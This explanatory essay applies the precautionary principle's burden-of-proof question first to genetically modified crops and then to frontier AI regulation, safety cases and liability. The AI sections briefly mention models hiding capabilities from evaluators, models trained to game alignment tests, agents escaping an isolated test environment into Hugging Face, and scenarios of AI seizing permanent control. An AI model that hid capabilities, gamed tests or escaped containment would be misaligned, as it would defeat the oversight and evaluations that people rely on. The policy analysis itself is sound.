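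Plant scientists at the University of Georgia's Parrott Lab reconstruct the disaster as a chain of events in which a gene makes a crop so desirable that the whole world plants it, a new disease wipes it out, and humanity starves. They object that this scenario ignores biological constraints. Their summary is somewhat unfair, since the argument they criticise also covers effects on health and wild plants, but it shows how many steps a route to ruin can involve. *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours modified crops, denies that "GMO" is a meaningful category, which would mean that no general statement about the risk of GMOs can be right.

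Taleb and colleagues answer that a probability expert doesn't need to be a carpenter to discuss roulette. Their critic at Big Think accepts this, at most, for the mathematical part of their argument. A probability expert can analyze roulette without knowing carpentry because everyone knows the rules of the game, but how far a modified gene spreads and whether natural selection removes it are questions for biologists.

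The authors' exceptions are also hard to explain. They exempt antibiotics as long as the scale stays local, yet doctors everywhere prescribe antibiotics, and their appendix lists drug-resistant bacteria among the side effects. Resistance spreads around the world and is difficult to reverse, so by their criteria it looks at least as system-wide as the risk from an insect-resistant eggplant.

The burden of proof therefore comes up twice. Before a company has to prove that its crop is safe, somebody must show that the crop belongs in the fourth quadrant. The authors think scientists can establish this by studying how connected a system is, without knowing what the harm would be. They don't assign that task to anyone or set a standard of proof for it. If critics only have to show that global harm is *possible*, they can trigger the principle with a plausible story. If they must show that it is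 likely, the principle would apply too late to prevent the unknown dangers it is meant to cover.

A 2019 Daily Maverick column compares the reversed burden to jailing people on mere suspicion. Quarantine is a closer comparison, because health officials confine people who have not been proved infectious, but they first need some reason to think those people were exposed.

### Modified crops since 2014

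In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of about 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than other foods, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did find that weeds and insects had evolved resistance, which was a serious problem for farmers. Modified genes had also reached wild relatives, but without demonstrated environmental harm. The authors were therefore right that genes escape, but there is so far no example of an escape leading to disaster. The committee also warned that long-term environmental effects are hard to assess.

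Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, but some of it is weak. At a seminar for Philippine judges in September 2026, the former public health dean Nina Gloriani said that data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and organised the seminar with an industry group.

### Golden rice in court

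Golden rice contains a precursor of vitamin A, and its developers hope it will reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* reports that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared it. The Philippine government permitted commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that develops the rice there.

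Farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued in October 2022. On 17 April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit and barred commercial planting of golden rice and an insect-resistant eggplant until government agencies submit "proof of safety" and show they have met all legal requirements. The judges pointed to conflicting scientific views and said the precautionary principle applies when full scientific certainty is lacking.

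This goes well beyond Rio's Principle 15, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It also applies at a much lower threshold than Taleb and colleagues propose. The environmental remedy the court granted requires a threat to people in at least two cities or provinces, and the judges did not have to find that anything like ruin was possible. They also did not say how strong the proof of safety must be.

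The ruling rested on failures of oversight as well as on precaution. The judges found that the government was not actively monitoring the crops, and that the committee that endorsed one golden rice field trial did not include a local elected official, as required. A regulator could correct both failures without learning anything new about the rice.

The court modified its decision on 15 August 2024, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse it. On 1 December 2025 the US Department of Agriculture reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Other modified crops have fared better. ISAAA reports that farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of modified corn by early 2025 and that regulators approved a modified rice with extra iron and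 zinc in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the farmers' network MASIPAG, one of the groups that had sued over golden rice, demanded that the government suspend the new rice too.

### Gene editing in the EU

European legislators have meanwhile changed which plants trigger the burden of proof. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) covers plants made with "new genomic techniques", chiefly gene editing, which lets breeders change a plant's DNA at chosen places. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, regulators judge such plants under the new rules by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them.

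Some of these plants will count as conventional once they pass a verification procedure. According to the European Commission, those with more complex changes stay under the older GMO law, so their developers still need a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from July 2028. The Commission was still collecting evidence for the detailed rules in September 2026.

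The law is less of a defeat for Taleb's side than it may seem. *The Precautionary Principle*, the project page of Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, defines GMOs as *transgenic* organisms and places the gene transfer involved in a risk class of its own. Breeders can edit a plant without adding any foreign gene, so many edited plants would fall outside that definition. The group's 2014 objection to fast, top-down engineering is harder to limit to transgenic organisms, since breeders can also edit plants quickly and seed companies can sell them worldwide.

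### What evidence would be enough?

Taleb and colleagues hold that a system-wide change needs "a very long history" before the lack of harm counts as evidence of safety. By a standard calculation, 95% confidence that the chance of ruin per trial is below p requires roughly 3/p trials in a row without ruin, which is the n at which (1 − p)^n falls to 5%. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials.

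If each year of planting is one trial, modified crops have had about 30 since the mid-1990s. Ordinary wheat would also have too few, since farming is only some 12,000 years old. If each field is a trial, Philippine corn alone may supply enough in a single season, but those fields share the same genes and pests, so they are not independent. The authors count trillions of separate trials in nature because natural variations mostly stay local. They don't count modified fields the same way because they think one mistake could affect them all.

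That makes their standard practically impossible to meet through experience. A company may not plant the crop until it has a long record, but it can build that record only by planting the crop. For a widely planted transgenic crop, requiring near-certainty amounts to a ban.

But the authors allow an exception when they recommend barriers that keep harm local. A developer could try to show that a plant is sterile, has no wild relatives nearby, or will grow only where nobody depends on it for food. Biologists can test claims like these in a few seasons, and ordinary risk management would apply to a plant that cannot spread, because it would no longer be in the fourth quadrant. The developer would then have to prove containment, which is much more reasonable to ask for than proof that nothing can ever go wrong.

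## Who should have to prove that AI is safe or dangerous?

Taleb and colleagues wanted to reverse the burden of proof only for technologies that could ruin everyone. Many people who work on AI think it is such a technology, and some have asked for the same reversal since at least 2023.

Researchers ran *evaluations*, tests of whether a language model can do something dangerous, such as help a terrorist make a pathogen. Some people treated a model as safe if the testers found nothing. Safety advocates objected that this left the burden of persuasion with small outside teams, which had less money and less access to the models than the developers. The tests could also miss dangers, especially if a model hid what it could do. The advocates wanted developers to supply evidence of safety and a government body to review that evidence before a model's release, as the FDA does with drugs.

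That proposal applies to any *frontier* model, meaning one among the most capable yet built, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. By default, the model stays unreleased. The advocates talked of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but admitted that nobody yet knew what evidence would provide it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand is a narrower one, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the demand on 22 October 2025 in a statement whose signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

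The prohibition applies to one type of system, superintelligence, which Hardin (2026) defines in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. By default, nobody may develop it, which is stricter than a ban on selling it because a company could not build one even to study it. The standard of proof is scientific consensus, though the signatories don't specify how broad it must be. Public buy-in isn't a standard of proof, since voters could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe.

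Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says this is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could meet the requirement.

The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, prefers to say that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to get that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development from the total, which would count the undecided as opponents.

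### Does AI fit the ruin argument?

Most harms from AI, such as those from a biased hiring program or a wrong medical answer, fall on particular people, and courts and regulators can deal with them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they say humanity could probably survive wars, engineered pandemics and extreme concentrations of power. The irreversible case is an AI capable enough to take control from people permanently. It might then kill everyone to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human survival. One could add a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, since a society that can never recover is ruined even if its members live.

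People disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In November 2025, Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on the podcast Doom Debates (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% if governments do nothing. He cited his own calculation that a leading method for controlling superintelligence fails 92% of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. But nobody has built the systems in that calculation, so it is weak evidence about the real odds.

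Ball also said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. This objection concerns the trigger, because the ruin argument applies only if the threat is realistic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These estimates are some evidence that the threat is realistic, though they don't explain how extinction would happen.

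Like modified crops, AI can also be hard to contain. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once someone has published or stolen the file. Testing is risky too. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A burden of proof that applies only at release can therefore come too late.

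### What would count as proof?

The most common objection is that nobody can prove an AI system safe, so requiring proof amounts to a ban. Critics who made this objection in 2023 also doubted that a softer requirement would be much better. A government office might ask for a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

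Ball pointed out that American regulators ask an aeroplane manufacturer for positive facts about a plane's parts, rather than proof that it will never crash. The manufacturer might have to show, for example, that the turbines have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard. Ball doubts that anyone can write a list of such facts for an AI system that can do almost anything.

Tegmark answered that a company need only show that the harms are small enough to accept. According to him, the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate this because they know a lot about how pumps and pipes fail, but there is no comparable knowledge about AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human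 control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more evidence and publish as much as they can, so that competitors can copy what works and outside scientists can judge for themselves. This puts the burden of production before the burden of persuasion, which is sensible when nobody knows what a persuasive case would contain. But it doesn't settle what should happen in the meantime, and the default favours companies if they keep building while the science matures.

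Requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban only for some systems. Testers can often show that a weak model would not help someone make a bioweapon, but nobody can currently show that a system smarter than everyone would stay under control. The signatories of the statement would accept a long wait for that proof.

### What should the law ask about?

A statute banning superintelligence has to define it. Ball imagined a system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but the statute might well prohibit it.

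Tegmark replied that the law could list unacceptable outcomes, such as overthrowing the government or teaching terrorists to make bioweapons, without mentioning superintelligence. If credible experts thought a system could do harm, the company would have to show that the system wouldn't cause any of these outcomes.

Ball worries that the list of requirements would grow. A board that included union representatives might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. He said he wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't be particularly concerned about the results. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Their positions are close here, and much of their remaining disagreement is about whether a regulator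 set up to answer one question would keep to that question.

### What does waiting cost?

Ball thinks requiring approval before release has enormous drawbacks, partly because it fixes today's assumptions in law. The FDA's large trials, for instance, work well for diseases that are much the same in everyone but poorly for treatments tailored to one patient. He would put a high burden of proof on anyone who proposes such a requirement. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", and he prefers to let people use a technology, deal with demonstrated harms through the courts, and write standards from experience.

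Tegmark agrees that this worked for cars and fire, where people could learn from their mistakes, but he thinks it fails for hydrogen bombs and superintelligence, where even one mistake is unacceptable. His approach would also keep most of AI's benefits, because companies could still build controllable tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He would much rather get superintelligence safely in 20 years than get it in three.

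But the 17 years between those dates are a risk trade-off, and he didn't estimate their cost. Suppose that superintelligence would immediately end all deaths from cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year. The delay would then cost:

17 × 10 million = 170 million lives

That is about 2% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only present people, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about two percentage points. The argument about delay is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is. Tegmark's estimate is easily high enough to allow a reduction that large, but Ball's is only 0.01%. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction.

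Another of Ball's objections resembles the problem with modified crops. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, somebody has to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. Under a ban, only a specially licensed group could do so, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball fears the tyranny of such a monopoly more than losing a race to China.

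### What if rivals go ahead?

A government can make its own companies wait, but it can't change the default in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global.

Their draft treaty uses computing power as the trigger, much as REACH uses tonnage. It prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Inspectors would track the specialised chips needed for such training. The limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would also restrict research that lets developers get more from the same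 chips. The proposal concedes that useful capabilities would be given up, that the United States would lose its lead, that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

Tegmark is more hopeful about China. He argues that the Communist Party likes control too much to let a company build something that could overthrow it. That is plausible, but a government might also believe its engineers when they say they can control the system. The objection about rivals is strong when one country acts alone, but weaker when the requirement is one a company could satisfy in a few months.

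### The burden developers put on themselves

Some developers already take precautions before a danger is proven. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model could do this. The developer bore the burden of proof, as in the strong version of the precautionary principle, but Anthropic released the model with more protection instead of delaying it.

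Anthropic wrote that rule itself and can change it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company has since abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Other companies' rules are generally looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company has no standard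 of proof to meet if it hasn't said how much risk is too much. The study scored only written policies, so actual practice may be better or worse.

### Safety cases

To convince others that an AI system is safe, a developer needs an argument as well as test results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three common lines of argument for AI: the model is unable to do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try.

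Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case and uses all three. Its section on *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent several milder kinds from causing a catastrophe. This structure lets a critic challenge a particular step in the argument. A pilot report a year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

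In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything.

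The review shows why the burden of proof matters. If critics had to show that the models were dangerous, they would lose, because METR thought the risk was low. On the same evidence, Anthropic would lose if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence, but would probably win if it only had to show that catastrophe was unlikely for now. That argument will get harder to make, because it depends on a weakness that developers are working to remove.

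There is a similar gap in METR's reviews of another danger, that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

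### What the laws require

No American state law or EU rule requires a developer to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also lower its risk of violating its framework by committing to less in it.

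New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it also requires developers to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest of the three. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But developers will not have to wait for an audit before releasing each new model.

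The EU AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". They can show compliance by signing a code of practice and sending their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This resembles a burden of persuasion, except that the company itself decides whether it has met the burden. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn once it is on the market.

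These laws mostly impose a burden of production, as registration does under REACH. American developers may end up with a lighter one. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz reports that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while setting a very high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

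### Making developers pay afterwards

*Strict liability* can put pressure on developers without requiring proof of safety in advance. A victim has to show only that the system caused the harm, whereas ordinary negligence law also requires showing that the developer was careless. A company can still release its model when it chooses, but it has a reason to look for dangers first, because it can be held liable even for those it didn't know about.

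The EU is moving some way in this direction. Its revised product liability directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for injuries caused by defects even if they were not at fault. The victim must still prove a defect, though a court can presume one if the technology makes that excessively difficult.

Liability is weakest against the largest risks. When Ball defended the courts as the main safeguard, Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball agreed and added that a pandemic could cause $100 trillion of damage, far more than any company could pay. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such a pandemic, and the company is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but bankruptcy limits the company's expected loss to $500 million, a two-hundredth of that amount.

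Compulsory insurance would raise that share a little. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a larger correction in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe made payment impossible. This works only if smaller accidents come first and courts can tell which of them were near misses.
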